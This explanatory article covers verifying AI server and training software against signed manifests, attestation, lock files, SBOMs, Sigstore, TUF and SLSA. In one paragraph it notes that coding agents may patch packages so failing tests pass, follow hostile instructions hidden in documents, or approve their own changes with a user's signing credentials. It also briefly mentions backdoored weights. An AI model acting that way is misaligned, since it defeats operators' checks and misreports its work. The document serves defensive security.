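# Checking AI training and serving software against trusted manifests

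## What a manifest check does and which layers it covers

An AI model runs on many layers of software, most of which its developer did not write. These layers include Python packages, a container image, an operating system, device drivers and the firmware (built-in software) of the machine's chips. A manifest lists what each layer should contain, usually with a cryptographic fingerprint for each item. A manifest check compares that list with what is on the machine, and it can reveal a file that someone has swapped, damaged or forgotten to update. One bad component can reach many machines quickly. In October 2026, users downloaded a malicious release of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects programs to AI models, about 49,000 times, according to a figure from the security firm Wiz cited in Martin (2026), *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

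### Digests, signatures and manifests

Take a file, greeting.txt, that holds the five letters "hello" and nothing else. SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash function, turns the file into a digest of 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters:

`2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824`

Now make the first letter a capital. That alters one byte of the file (one bit of that byte, in fact), and the digest becomes:

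`185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969`

CodeKit's *Understanding SHA-256 Hash* gives both values. Anyone can reproduce them at a command line, provided the text editor has not added a line break after the last letter, because that sixth byte would produce a different digest.

The digest has the same length for a five-byte file and a weights file of many gigabytes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) calls a hash function secure if nobody can feasibly find a message that fits a given digest, or two different messages with the same digest. CS 161's *Cryptographic Hashes*, course notes from the University of California, Berkeley, adds second preimage resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly build a different file with the same digest as a given file. This keeps an outsider from replacing a listed file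 unnoticed. Collision resistance, which covers any two files with the same digest, matters more when the supplier is the attacker, because a supplier who chooses both files could submit a harmless one for review and ship the other. According to the Berkeley notes, finding a collision in a 256-bit hash function takes about 2^128 operations. The notes class the older functions MD5 and SHA-1 as insecure, so a manifest that relies on either offers weak protection against a deliberate attack.

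A digest helps only if the person checking has the right one. The same notes describe a user who downloads the Ubuntu operating system and compares the file with a digest that Ubuntu's developers have published through many channels, including newspapers. An attacker who can also alter the digest can change the software and supply a new digest that matches it. A digest on the same web page as the download therefore offers little protection against someone who controls the page.

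Digital signatures ease this problem. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature over the data (in practice over its digest), and anyone with the matching public key can check it. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* describes using signatures to detect unauthorized changes, authenticate the signer, and give the recipient evidence of who signed the data that can be shown to a third party. The checker then needs a trusted way to obtain one public key instead of every digest.

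A manifest for greeting.txt needs only one line, with the file's name and its digest. That entry is a reference value, which vendors call a golden measurement. To check the file against a signed manifest, a program first verifies the signature with a public key it already holds, then computes the digest of the file on disk and compares it with the one in the manifest. Hardware makers use the same kind of signed manifest, called a reference integrity manifest (RIM), for firmware and drivers. The industry specification, Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Information Model*, requires a RIM to identify its issuer and the device concerned, contain the expected measurements, and carry its own integrity protection, such as a signature.

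### Measurements and the root of trust

In the greeting.txt example, the checker reads the file directly. A remote machine has to report its own digests, and malware on that machine could send whatever digest the checker expects. The usual remedy is to record the digest of each piece of code before it runs. A digest that the system being checked records in this way is called a measurement.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the process for a device with three layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader (the small program that loads the operating system) and then starts it. The bootloader does the same for the operating system's kernel. The final report holds separate measurements of the bootloader and the kernel. The bootloader must not be able to alter the measurements of itself, so the read-only code either signs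 them or stores them where later code cannot tamper with them.

Nothing measured the read-only code. Every check relies on some unmeasured component like this, called a root of trust, which NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* defines as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". A check of a remote machine against a signed manifest has at least two roots of trust, the hardware that signs the measurements and the authority whose key signs the manifest. An attacker who controls either one can produce a match at will.

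### An eight-GPU server, layer by layer

A concrete machine makes the rest easier to follow. Suppose a company runs one server with eight NVIDIA GPUs, the processors that do most of a model's arithmetic. The server answers customers' requests with an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the learned numbers (the weights) for anyone to download. From the bottom up, its layers are these:

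| Layer | What it holds on this server | Who can supply reference values |
|---|---|---|
| Device firmware | Firmware of the mainboard, its management controller, the eight GPUs, the switches that link them and the network cards | The maker of each device |
| Boot chain | Bootloader and operating system kernel | The Linux distributor |
| Operating system and drivers | System programs, libraries, the GPU driver | The Linux distributor; NVIDIA for the driver |
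| Container image | A packaged file system with its own libraries and Python interpreter | Whoever builds the image, often the operator |
| Python packages | The inference server (the program that loads the model and answers requests) and the packages it needs | The packages' maintainers |
| Model code | Configuration, tokenizer files, any Python that comes with the model | The model's developer |
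| Model weights | Large files of learned numbers | The model's developer |

No single company knows enough to write this whole manifest. NVIDIA covers part of the lower layers with a public RIM service. A page on the wiki of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, describes the service's entries for GPU firmware, drivers, network cards and switches. The operator has to gather or compute the rest of the manifest.

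The boundaries between layers are also not always clear. For instance, when a GPU container starts, the container software usually mounts the driver's libraries into it from the host, so the digest of the container image does not cover them.

The order of checks also matters because a program gets information about its surroundings through the layers below it. A hostile kernel can give a checking program a clean copy of a file while running a different one. Birkholz and colleagues make the general point that a verdict about an application often rests on the assumption that the firmware or software beneath it has reported accurately. On a server with an unknown kernel, a digest check of the weights can still catch a damaged download, but it is weak evidence against tampering by an intruder.

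A training cluster has the same layers but is harder to check, for three reasons. First, it may have hundreds or thousands of servers, and when one fails during a run, technicians install a replacement whose firmware may differ from that of the others. Second, researchers edit training scripts between runs and sometimes during them, so a manifest can be out of date within hours. Third, the run produces the weights, so nobody can know their digests beforehand. A serving company can list the digests of a finished model in advance, but a training cluster has to compute the digest of each checkpoint (a copy of the half-trained weights, saved at intervals) as it writes the file. A later comparison can show that the checkpoint has not changed since then, but not whether the training that produced it ran as intended.

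### Three questions that people confuse

Are these the expected bytes? Comparing digests answers this, as long as the reference value is right.

A digest doesn't show who made a file or how, and a bare signature shows little about either. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for securing software supply chains, says that a plain signature over a file conveys one bit of information. The signer and the checker must agree beforehand on what that bit means, such as "we built this" or "this is fit for release". A provenance statement is a signed record that makes the meaning explicit. It identifies the file by its digest and can include the build command and all the dependencies.

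The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM shows why the second question must be answered separately. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* reports that versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 had no matching release in the project's official GitHub repository. PyPI, the public index most Python users install packages from, publishes a digest for whatever file a maintainer's account uploads, so a download of either version would have matched PyPI's digest. A checker that required a provenance statement tying the package to a release in the official repository would have found no such release.

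Files on disk that match the manifest may differ from the code that is running. Suppose an administrator on the example server updates a package on disk while the inference server, which started last week, goes on running the old code from memory. A scan of the disk finds the new version and reports a match. An intruder can exploit the same gap by altering a running program in memory and leaving its file alone. Measuring code when it loads helps, but the measurements go out of date. A verifier normally sends the machine a nonce, an unpredictable number that the machine must include in its signed report. This proves that the machine signed the report after the nonce arrived. As Birkholz and colleagues note, however, the values in the report may date from boot, long before, and the machine's state may change immediately after it reports. Such a check can establish at most what was running when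 the machine last took a measurement.

Engineers call the answers to both the second and the third question "attestation". Remote attestation is the protocol by which a machine sends signed measurements of itself to a verifier elsewhere. A "software attestation", in SLSA's usage, is a signed statement about a file, such as a provenance statement, and the SLSA page warns readers not to confuse the two. A package with a valid provenance statement may never run, and a server can pass remote attestation while running a container image of unknown origin if the operator has listed that image's digest.

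### Who does what in remote attestation

Most vendors now take their remote attestation terms from the IETF's RATS architecture (Birkholz et al.). It defines roles, and one organization may hold several of them.

The attester is the machine that must report on its own state, in this case the eight-GPU server. The server actually contains several attesters, since a GPU or a network card can sign measurements of its own firmware. The RATS document calls such a machine a composite device. Its example is a large router in which one main slot collects the signed reports of the other slots and passes them on. On the server, host software would collect the reports.

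The verifier is the program that evaluates those reports. It might run on a separate machine the company owns, or a vendor might offer it as a service. It checks the signatures, then compares each measurement with a reference value under a policy that its owner has set. The policy can require one exact digest, or it can accept any member of a set, such as three approved driver versions, or any value within a range.

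Reference value providers supply the expected values. In the example, they are NVIDIA, the Linux distributor, the model's developer and the company itself. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that, for its networking products, NVIDIA is both the reference value provider and the endorser, the party that vouches for a device's ability to measure and sign correctly. A verifier that accepts both the reference values and the endorsement relies on NVIDIA for the expected firmware values and for assurance that the chip reports its firmware correctly.

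The relying party acts on the verdict. On the example server, this could be a key service that releases the decryption key for a private, fine-tuned copy of the model only after the server passes. It could also be a customer who wants to know what is on the machine before sending it medical records. If the company owns the server and is also the verifier and the relying party, the check protects the company from intruders and its own mistakes, but the customer still has to take the company's word for the result.

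### Where wrong bytes come from

A compromised supplier is the hardest case for a manifest check. If an attacker gets into the systems where a vendor builds its driver, the vendor may unknowingly sign the altered driver and list its digest in the manifest, in which case every comparison will succeed.

Someone who steals a maintainer's password or access token may be able to upload a malicious version of the software directly, under the project's real name. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that the attacker in October instead used stolen GitHub tokens to point LiteLLM's own release pipeline at a malicious repository, then to trigger and approve the release. An operator who has recorded the digest of last month's version and installs only that version will refuse the new file. The check fails if the operator fetches the latest version along with its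 digest, because the two will match.

Insiders can often change both the server and its manifest. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the whole process loses its integrity once an attacker can modify the reference values or the policy. The defence is to prevent the people who administer the server from signing its manifest.

An automated agent with write access resembles an insider, though it may intend no harm. Coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands for a user, can patch an installed package to make a failing test pass, or follow hostile instructions hidden in a document they read. An agent often works under its user's credentials, so the logs may not show which of them made a change. If those credentials also allow signing, the agent can approve its own change.

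Manifest checks are most effective against accidental errors, such as a download that stopped early, a driver left over from before an upgrade, or the wrong revision of a model. In these cases, nobody is adapting to evade the checks.

### What a match cannot show

A match shows that the bytes are the ones listed in the manifest, but not that the listed code is safe. The RATS document describes systems in "a good state (for some value of "good")". If the approved version of the inference server has a flaw that lets strangers run commands, every machine with that version passes. Similarly, if the model's developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, has planted a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase), the digest of those weights will match on every server that downloads them intact. Finding the flaw or the backdoor takes code review and testing of the model,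 which must happen before anyone signs the manifest.

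## Writing the manifest: what to list and how to compute it

For the layers above the driver, the company with the eight-GPU server has to work out most of the reference values itself. It is easiest to follow the order of the build by pinning the Python packages, building a container image from them, and then starting the image once on a test machine to see what else it loads.

### Lock files for Python packages

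A manifest entry such as "numpy 2.2.3" names a release, which can contain many files. The sample lock file in the Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* lists two for numpy 2.2.3, a Windows file of 12,626,357 bytes and a Linux file of 16,116,679 bytes. Both are wheels, the pre-built archives that Python's standard installer, pip, uses by default. The version number doesn't distinguish between them, and checking it wouldn't detect an altered file with the same name on a company's internal mirror.

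A lock file solves this by fixing the digest of each file as well as the version. pip's older format puts the digests into an ordinary list of requirements:

```
FooProject == 1.2 \
    --hash=sha256:2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824 \
    --hash=sha256:486ea46224d1bb4fb680f34f7c9ad96a8f24ec88be73ea8e5a6c65260e9cb8a7
```

This entry comes from *Secure installs*, a guide by the Python Packaging Authority (PyPA), which maintains pip. FooProject is invented, and its first digest is the one for the word "hello" in greeting.txt. An entry can have several digests so the engineer can allow a wheel for each platform, or a source archive as well.

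Once any entry has a digest, pip by default requires a digest and an exact version for every package, including indirect dependencies. Otherwise an attacker could get in through a package without a digest. uv, a popular alternative, by default checks the digests it finds and ignores missing ones, according to its source code on docs.rs. pip 26.2 added an option that relaxes pip's rule, according to PyPA's *Announcement* (2026). Both installers have a `--require-hashes` option that makes a missing digest an error, and a company that wants a complete manifest should set it.

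The engineer can get digests from PyPI, which sends one with each download link, but PyPA does not count this digest as protection against tampering because it arrives with the file. Copying it into a lock file keeps out later substitutes, but if the first file was already malicious, it will still pass the check. Before locking a new release, the engineer should compare it with something PyPI does not control, such as a provenance statement from the project's build system.

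The newer format, pylock.toml, became a Python standard in April 2025. Part of its entry for the Linux build of numpy, with a comment in place of the long file name, looks like this:

```
# numpy 2.2.3, wheel for 64-bit Linux
size = 16116679
hashes = {sha256 = '3b787adbf04b0db1967798dba8da1af07e387908ed1553a0d6e74c084d1ceafe'}
```

The standard requires at least one digest for each downloaded archive. For code from a version control system such as Git, it requires the exact commit ID. The entry may also record the branch or tag the developer asked for, but an installer must not use that name to fetch the code. A package installed from a local directory has no digest field, so if the company patches its inference server, it should build the patched copy into a wheel and lock the wheel.

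Engineers generate these files with a command rather than writing them by hand. When Simon Willison (2026) ran `pip lock` on two packages, it wrote a 519-line file covering them and their dependencies. According to Arch Linux's manual page *pip lock.1*, the result is guaranteed only for the Python version and platform on which the command ran, so the engineer should run it inside the same base image the server will use, not on a laptop. Installing from the file is an even newer feature. PyPA's *Announcement* of pip 26.1 calls it experimental and warns that a later release may change or remove it.

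### Container images by digest

Container images have the same problem in a worse form. A tag such as `inference:1.4` is a label, and anyone with write access to the registry (the server that stores images) can usually move it to a different image. Two servers that download the same tag a day apart may end up with different software. A reference by digest avoids this. With the digest of greeting.txt standing in for a real one, it looks like this:

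`registry.example/inference@sha256:2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824`

A container image consists of several compressed archives, called layers, and a configuration file with the default command and environment variables. A small JSON document lists the digest of each, and the image's digest is the SHA-256 of that document. Changing one byte in a layer therefore changes the layer's digest, the document, and the image's digest. If the image supports several kinds of processor, the digest may belong to an index that points to a separate document for each. The manifest should then record both the index's digest and the digest of the document for the relevant processor.

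The build file can also introduce drift. If it starts from `ubuntu:24.04`, the build uses whatever image that tag points to that day. Putting the base image's digest in the first line prevents this.

### Files that inventories miss

The engineer now starts the container on the test machine and logs every file that the inference server opens. Some of these files won't appear in the lock file, and the image digest doesn't cover all of them either.

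Compiled libraries inside wheels are the largest group. On this server they include NVIDIA's CUDA runtime, cuDNN (routines for neural networks) and NCCL (which moves data between GPUs). The PyTorch wheel either contains copies of these libraries or requires separate NVIDIA wheels that do, depending on the build. The operating system's package manager has no record of these copies, and the machine may also have a different version of cuDNN installed system-wide. The wheel's digest covers the bundled copy, but an engineer who searches the inventory for cuDNN may find the wrong version or nothing.

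Bundling is common well beyond AI. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) examined the top 100,000 packages on PyPI. Only 1,878 of them bundled outside libraries directly, but they reached 28% of PyPI through dependencies. The wheel for igraph, a graph-analysis package, contained a copy of the libxml2 library that came from a Red Hat system and had a known vulnerability. If the wheel is installed on a Debian server, Debian's security updates don't fix that copy.

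Tracing such a copy takes some work because the usual packaging tool rewrites part of the file's metadata, so the whole-file digest no longer matches the distributor's. Alexopoulos and colleagues hashed only the executable code and read-only data, which the tool doesn't change, and looked up the hash in a database of old operating system packages. For libraries with no match, they tried to read the version from the library itself. Together, the two methods established the exact origin in 73.4% of cases.

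The exact version matters for more than security. *Mojo* (2026) notes that upgrading cuDNN can change which routine the library picks for a given input, even if the user's code stays the same. The manifest should list each of these libraries by path and digest, as well as the wheel that contains them.

Python's startup files are easier to overlook. Each time Python starts, it reads the files ending in `.pth` in its package directory and executes any line that begins with `import`. It also loads a module called `sitecustomize` if it finds one. An intruder can add such a file without changing any listed file, so a checker that only goes through the manifest's entries will still report a match. The manifest has to list the complete contents of the directory, and the checker has to treat any extra file as a failure.

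Python also caches a compiled copy of each module. By default it runs the cached copy if the timestamp and size recorded in it match the source file, so an intruder can replace the cache without changing the source. Leaving these caches out of the image and mounting the package directory read-only prevents this, but makes startup slower.

GPU kernels are small programs that run on the GPU and are unrelated to the operating system's kernel. They may not exist yet when the engineer writes the manifest.

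*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how the compiler's output is compiled again at run time for the particular GPU in the machine. PyTorch's compiler and similar tools generate more kernels as the server runs and keep them in a cache directory. The company can fill the cache on the test machine, add it to the image and list the files, but it must repeat this whenever the GPU model changes and often after a driver upgrade. Or it can start every server with an empty cache that only the inference server's account can write to, and list the compiler instead. That is less work but leaves the generated code unchecked.

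Some programs download files the first time they need them, such as a tokenizer's vocabulary or a small helper model. The same request may later return a different file. The engineer should let the test run fetch these files, copy them into the image, and then block the server's access to the internet. If the engineer has missed a file, the program will then report an error instead of silently downloading it.

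Settings can change which code runs without changing any file. The environment variable `LD_PRELOAD` makes Linux load an extra library ahead of all others, and some inference servers have an option to run Python code shipped with a model. The container image's configuration file records the default command and environment variables, but whoever launches the container can override them. The manifest therefore needs to list the final command line and environment variables, leaving out passwords and access keys.

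### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a piece of software. Its main use is searching. For example, when someone announces a flaw in a library, a company can look up which of its servers have it. The two common formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample CycloneDX entry with a package's name (facenet-pytorch), version (2.5.3), author, licence and standard identifier, `pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3`.

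That entry has no digest, so nobody could use it to check a file. Both formats have a field for digests, but generators don't always fill it. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2024) found that the officially recognised generator for Python wrote no digests for dependencies.

The lists themselves are often incomplete. Wang and colleagues ran six generators on 3,287 public repositories, in their October 2024 versions and again a year later. To measure accuracy, they picked 100 Python repositories at random and established the true dependencies by reading the metadata files and every import statement, with two people checking each entry. This gave 660 packages, and the October 2024 tools did as follows:

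| Generator | Repositories with a usable SBOM | Real dependencies found | Listed packages that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| gh-sbom | 36 | 58.5% | 73.8% |
| cdxgen | 98 | 43.0% | 29.8% |
| sbom-tool | 100 | 24.4% | 14.5% |
| ort | 84 | 16.9% | 12.0% |
| Syft | 100 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| ScanCode | 100 | none | none |

The last column is probably too harsh, because a tool that correctly listed a dependency of a dependency could lose marks if the reference list lacked it. The low figures for dependencies found are harder to excuse. gh-sbom's result covers only 36 repositories, because the tool works only where the owner has enabled GitHub's dependency graph. Average agreement between the tools on Python packages was 10.1% in 2024 and 8.4% in 2025, so newer versions did not bring them closer together.

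Much of the trouble comes from the tools' input. Nearly three quarters of the 660 packages had no stated version. Some projects list their dependencies in a file with an unusual name, and a package's import name can differ from its name on PyPI (programs import opencv-python as `cv2`). Some tools fill the gaps by querying PyPI or trying an installation, which produces exact versions that the developers never chose.

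The same kind of tool does far better when given lock files. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, ran Syft and another generator, Trivy, on the lock files of 65 Python projects. Both tools listed all 1,997 dependencies and added none. The results were scored against the same lock files, so the test shows that the tools read lock files correctly but does not show whether the installed software matched them. Of 243 Python repositories, only 23 came with a lock file, and the automated attempt to create one succeeded for only 42 of the rest.

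The company should generate its software bill of materials (SBOM) from its existing lock file and the finished image, never from the source repository alone. A complete list of packages would still omit the copy of cuDNN inside a wheel, so the engineer also has to add the libraries loaded during the test run.

### Recording a training job

SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX both have extensions for AI, with fields for a model and the data that went into it. People call a manifest with these fields an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM. If the model's developer fills in the fields by hand, a reader has to trust the developer that they are correct.

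*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype platform that writes the manifest instead of leaving it to the developer. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings such as the number of epochs (passes through the data), but cannot run their own code on the platform. A worker machine fetches the files and trains the model in a container. It then computes SHA-256 digests of the inputs and outputs, and records the settings and the container image. The worker puts the digests into a signed record in the format of in-toto, a framework for documenting each step of a software supply chain. It also writes and signs an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) in CycloneDX format that refers to this record. Anyone with the platform's public key can check both signatures and compare a model file with its recorded digest.

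The extra work took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds per job on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. That is about 3% of the shortest job and under 0.2% of the longest. These were small jobs on one machine with a single consumer GPU. The extra work will take longer for large jobs, because hashing has to read every byte. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a terabyte of training data would take about 17 minutes, which is still very little compared with a training run of several weeks.

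The prototype's restrictions are a bigger drawback than its computing time. It accepts only classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow, whereas researchers on a real training cluster edit their scripts constantly. Vandendriessche and colleagues openly accept this limit, because a user who could run arbitrary code on the worker could also falsify the record. The platform is therefore a root of trust, but its AIBOMs do not yet include digests of the platform's own code. The platform would also accept a poisoned dataset in a valid format and record a correct digest for it.

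*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) relies on processors that isolate the training job and report measurements of it. This reduces how much a customer has to trust the platform's operator, but the operator needs such processors.

### Reproducible builds

The lock file ties the server to particular wheels but doesn't show that those wheels came from the public source code. If the build is reproducible, anyone can check this by compiling the same source with the same tools and instructions and comparing digests. If several independent parties get the published digest, an attacker could have tampered with the official build only by also compromising all their machines, or something they share, such as the source or the compiler. Rebuilding would have exposed the malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026, which had no matching release to build from.

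Most software does not rebuild identically without effort. Compilers and packaging tools record the build time and directory, and parallel jobs can finish in a different order. Alexopoulos and colleagues could not cover libraries compiled from source in their database because the same source yields different hashes from one compilation to the next.

Large GPU libraries are also difficult to reproduce. PyTorch can use several alternative mathematical libraries, and *The challenge of reproducible ML* (2021) notes that a thorough comparison would have to cover the different build options too. A rebuilder must match all of these, along with the CUDA version and the list of GPU models to compile for. Outsiders cannot rebuild cuDNN or cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, because NVIDIA does not publish their source, although NCCL's source is public.

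Linux distributions have got much further. Debian has tested its packages for reproducibility for more than a decade, and the large majority now pass. Debian and Arch Linux also have public services that rebuild the packages users download and compare the results. Ubuntu, a common choice for GPU servers, takes most of its source code from Debian but compiles it separately, so a successful rebuild of a Debian package does not verify Ubuntu's version. PyTorch publishes its build scripts but does not promise that other people's builds will match its official GPU wheels bit for bit.

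Alexopoulos and colleagues identified libraries by comparing only the parts of a file that should be stable, which is weaker than comparing the whole file. The metadata they left out includes the names of other libraries to load and where to look for them, so an attacker could redirect a program without changing the hashed code.

The company can build its own patched inference server and container image on two machines with different administrators, using fixed timestamps and locked inputs, and sign the manifest only if the digests match. For the official PyTorch wheel and NVIDIA's libraries, it can record the digests and keep its own copies of the files. Every server then gets the same bytes, but the company still has to trust the suppliers' build machines.

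## Signing manifests and delivering them to the machines that need them

The company now has a manifest that two build machines agree on. The eight-GPU server has to receive the current manifest, unaltered. A signature lets the server detect changes to a manifest. Keeping out old manifests is harder, because their signatures stay valid.

### Signing with a long-lived key

The simplest arrangement is one key pair that lasts for years. An engineer generates it, installs the public key on every server and keeps the private key on the machine that builds the manifest. The servers reject any manifest without a valid signature made with the private key.

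Linux distributions have signed packages this way for decades. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how Debian builds packages on its own machines, from source that a vetted group uploads, and signs them with an archive key, so a few people look after a few keys. PyPI accepts uploads from anyone with an account, so every maintainer who wanted to sign needed their own key. In May 2023 it stopped accepting signatures made with PGP, a much older signing tool. According to *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026), almost nobody could verify the PGP signatures it already had.

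The other weakness is that the signing key can be stolen. A key used for automatic signing has to be on a networked machine, and an intruder on that machine can sign anything. The company could keep the key on a hardware token in a safe, but somebody would have to fetch it for every release. That is tolerable for a serving manifest that changes once a month, but not for training scripts that change several times a day. After a theft, the engineer has to install a new public key on every server. Old signatures are also in doubt, because the thief can backdate new ones.

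### Keyless signing with Sigstore

Sigstore, an open-source project with a free public signing service, does away with the long-lived key. People call the method keyless, although it does use a key, which the signer throws away after a few minutes. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* sets out most of the steps:

1. The build job asks the service it runs on, such as GitHub Actions, for an identity token. This is a short-lived signed message that names the repository and the workflow (the file of build instructions).
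2. The job generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks that the token has not expired and that the named service really issued it. It returns a certificate that ties the public key to the repository and workflow. Nesbitt gives the certificate's lifetime as ten minutes.
4. The job signs the manifest with the private key and deletes the key.
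5. The signature and certificate go into Rekor, Sigstore's public transparency log.

The certificate has expired by the time the server checks the manifest a month later, but this doesn't matter if a timestamp from the log or a separate time service shows that the job signed within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime. The server then compares the identity in the certificate with the one it expects. Its configuration therefore contains an identity such as "release.yml in example-co/inference" instead of a public key, and an intruder gains nothing by copying it.

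In exchange, the company has to trust Fulcio, which could in principle issue a certificate in the name of the company's workflow to somebody else. PyPI's documentation compares this with HTTPS, where browsers trust certificate authorities. Fulcio's certificates go into a separate public log, where the company can look for any that its own jobs did not request. An attacker who gets code running inside the build job can still steal the identity token, as several attackers did in 2026.

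Rekor's entries are public. A company that doesn't want to reveal its repository names, or how often it releases, can run its own copy of Sigstore or keep a long-lived key for internal manifests.

### What a transparency log proves

A checker needs evidence that an entry is in the log but cannot download the whole log every time, so Rekor uses a Merkle tree. The log's software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the digests in pairs until only one, the root, is left. The log operator signs the root.

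Suppose the log has eight entries and the company's signature is entry 3. The inclusion proof consists of three digests: one for entry 4, one covering entries 1 and 2, and one covering entries 5 to 8. The checker already has entry 3 and computes the rest, with `+` meaning that two digests are joined end to end:

```
a    = hash(entry 3)
b    = hash(a + digest of entry 4)
c    = hash(digest of entries 1-2 + b)
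root = hash(c + digest of entries 5-8)
```

If the result equals the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. To fake a proof for a missing entry, an attacker would have to find different inputs that lead to the same root, which SHA-256 makes infeasible. (Real logs also put a marker byte in front of each input, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as an entry.)

Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the inclusion proof, so a log of 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) entries needs 30 digests of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. A list of all the entries' digests would take about 34 gigabytes. The proof is small enough to be sent with the file, so a server without internet access can check it. According to PyPI's documentation, a statement counts as verified only if it includes inclusion proofs from both Rekor and Fulcio's log.

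A similar short proof, called a consistency proof, shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Anyone who kept yesterday's root can use it to detect a deletion. A dishonest operator could still show one log to the company and another to the server. Independent parties can catch this by comparing the signed roots they have received.

A log only helps if somebody reads it. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's GitHub account and publishes a release, the maintainer can find the log entry and the workflow run that produced it. The company can also set an alert for every new entry that carries its release workflow's identity. But Rekor records a signature on malware just like any other, and servers may have installed the file before anyone sees the alert.

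The log helped after attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library, in December 2024. Nesbitt reports that investigators learned from the log that the first malicious files came from the project's own workflow. The attackers uploaded a second batch with an old token, and those files had no signed statements. This evidence sped up the investigation, but the log did not stop either batch.

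### Keeping manifests current with The Update Framework

An attacker who controls the company's download server can keep serving a genuine manifest from before the company fixed a serious flaw. The Update Framework (TUF) grew out of research in the late 2000s on such weaknesses in Linux updaters. Its designers assumed somebody would eventually break into the download server, so they divided signing among four roles with separate keys.

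The company might set it up like this:

| Role | What it signs | Signatures needed | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The valid keys for every role | Three of five, all offline | One year |
| Targets | The name, size and digest of each manifest | Two of three, all offline | Three months |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets file | One, on a separate machine | One week |
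| Timestamp | The version of the current snapshot | One, online | One day |

The server comes with a first copy of the root file. To update, it looks for a newer root, then fetches the timestamp file, the snapshot, the targets files and the manifest. It checks the signatures at each step, and it also checks the version number and expiry date of every file except the manifest.

In a rollback attack, an attacker offers the server an older version than the one it has. The server records the highest version numbers it has received and rejects anything lower. A newly installed server has no such record, so it has to rely on the expiry dates.

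A freeze attack hides a new version by continuing to serve the old files. With these settings, the server detects this after a day, when the timestamp file expires. The server's clock must be correct, because an attacker who can turn it back can make an expired file look current.

Mix-and-match attacks combine genuine files from different dates. If one targets file covers the Python packages and another covers the GPU driver, an attacker could serve June's packages with September's driver, a combination the company never tested. The signed snapshot file specifies the version of both targets files, so the server rejects the pair.

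Nesbitt says that an intruder on the download server gets only the timestamp key and can use it only to declare the existing files current. The intruder can still continue a freeze by signing a new timestamp every day, but in this example the freeze ends when the snapshot expires, up to a week later. Adding a malicious manifest would take two targets keys, so no single insider can approve one either. Replacing the keys would take three root keys. Since the old root keys have to sign any new root file, the company can replace a lost key without visiting each server.

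Sigstore distributes its own public keys through The Update Framework, and five people hold the hardware keys for its root. Everyone who checks a keyless signature therefore relies indirectly on those five people.

### Provenance statements and SLSA build levels

The Update Framework gets the approved file to the server, but it carries no information about how somebody built that file. A provenance statement fills this gap. In the SLSA format it is a signed JSON document with nested fields. For a wheel of the company's patched inference server, a checker would read these:

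| Field | Example | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | `inference-1.4-py3-none-any.whl`, digest `2cf24dba…9824` | The file itself |
| Builder | GitHub's hosted machines | The list of builders the company trusts |
| Source repository | `example-co/inference` | The expected repository |
| Workflow | `release.yml` at tag `v1.4` | The expected release workflow |
| Source commit | A full Git commit ID | The commit that reviewers approved |
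| Parameters | Options chosen by whoever started the build | The options the company allows |

If a checker only tests whether a valid statement exists, an attacker can pass by building malware in their own repository and getting a valid statement for it. SLSA recommends a policy that requires the expected builder.

SLSA's build levels describe how hard it is to falsify the statement. At level 1 the producer supplies a statement but need not sign it, which is enough to catch mistakes such as a release from the wrong branch. At level 2 a hosted build service produces and signs the statement, so an outsider cannot get one that points to a repository they don't control. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build cannot plant files in a cache that another build uses, and the build's own steps cannot reach the signing key.

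In practice, level 2 means trusting every developer who can influence the build, whereas level 3 means trusting the build service. On GitHub, a project currently reaches level 3 by calling a shared workflow, which means trusting whoever controls that workflow. A checker has to work out the level from the builder's identity and what it knows about that builder, which is easy to get wrong. After attackers hijacked the release pipeline of the TanStack JavaScript packages in May 2026, several reports said the malicious packages had level 3 statements, but according to SLSA the build platform did not meet level 3.

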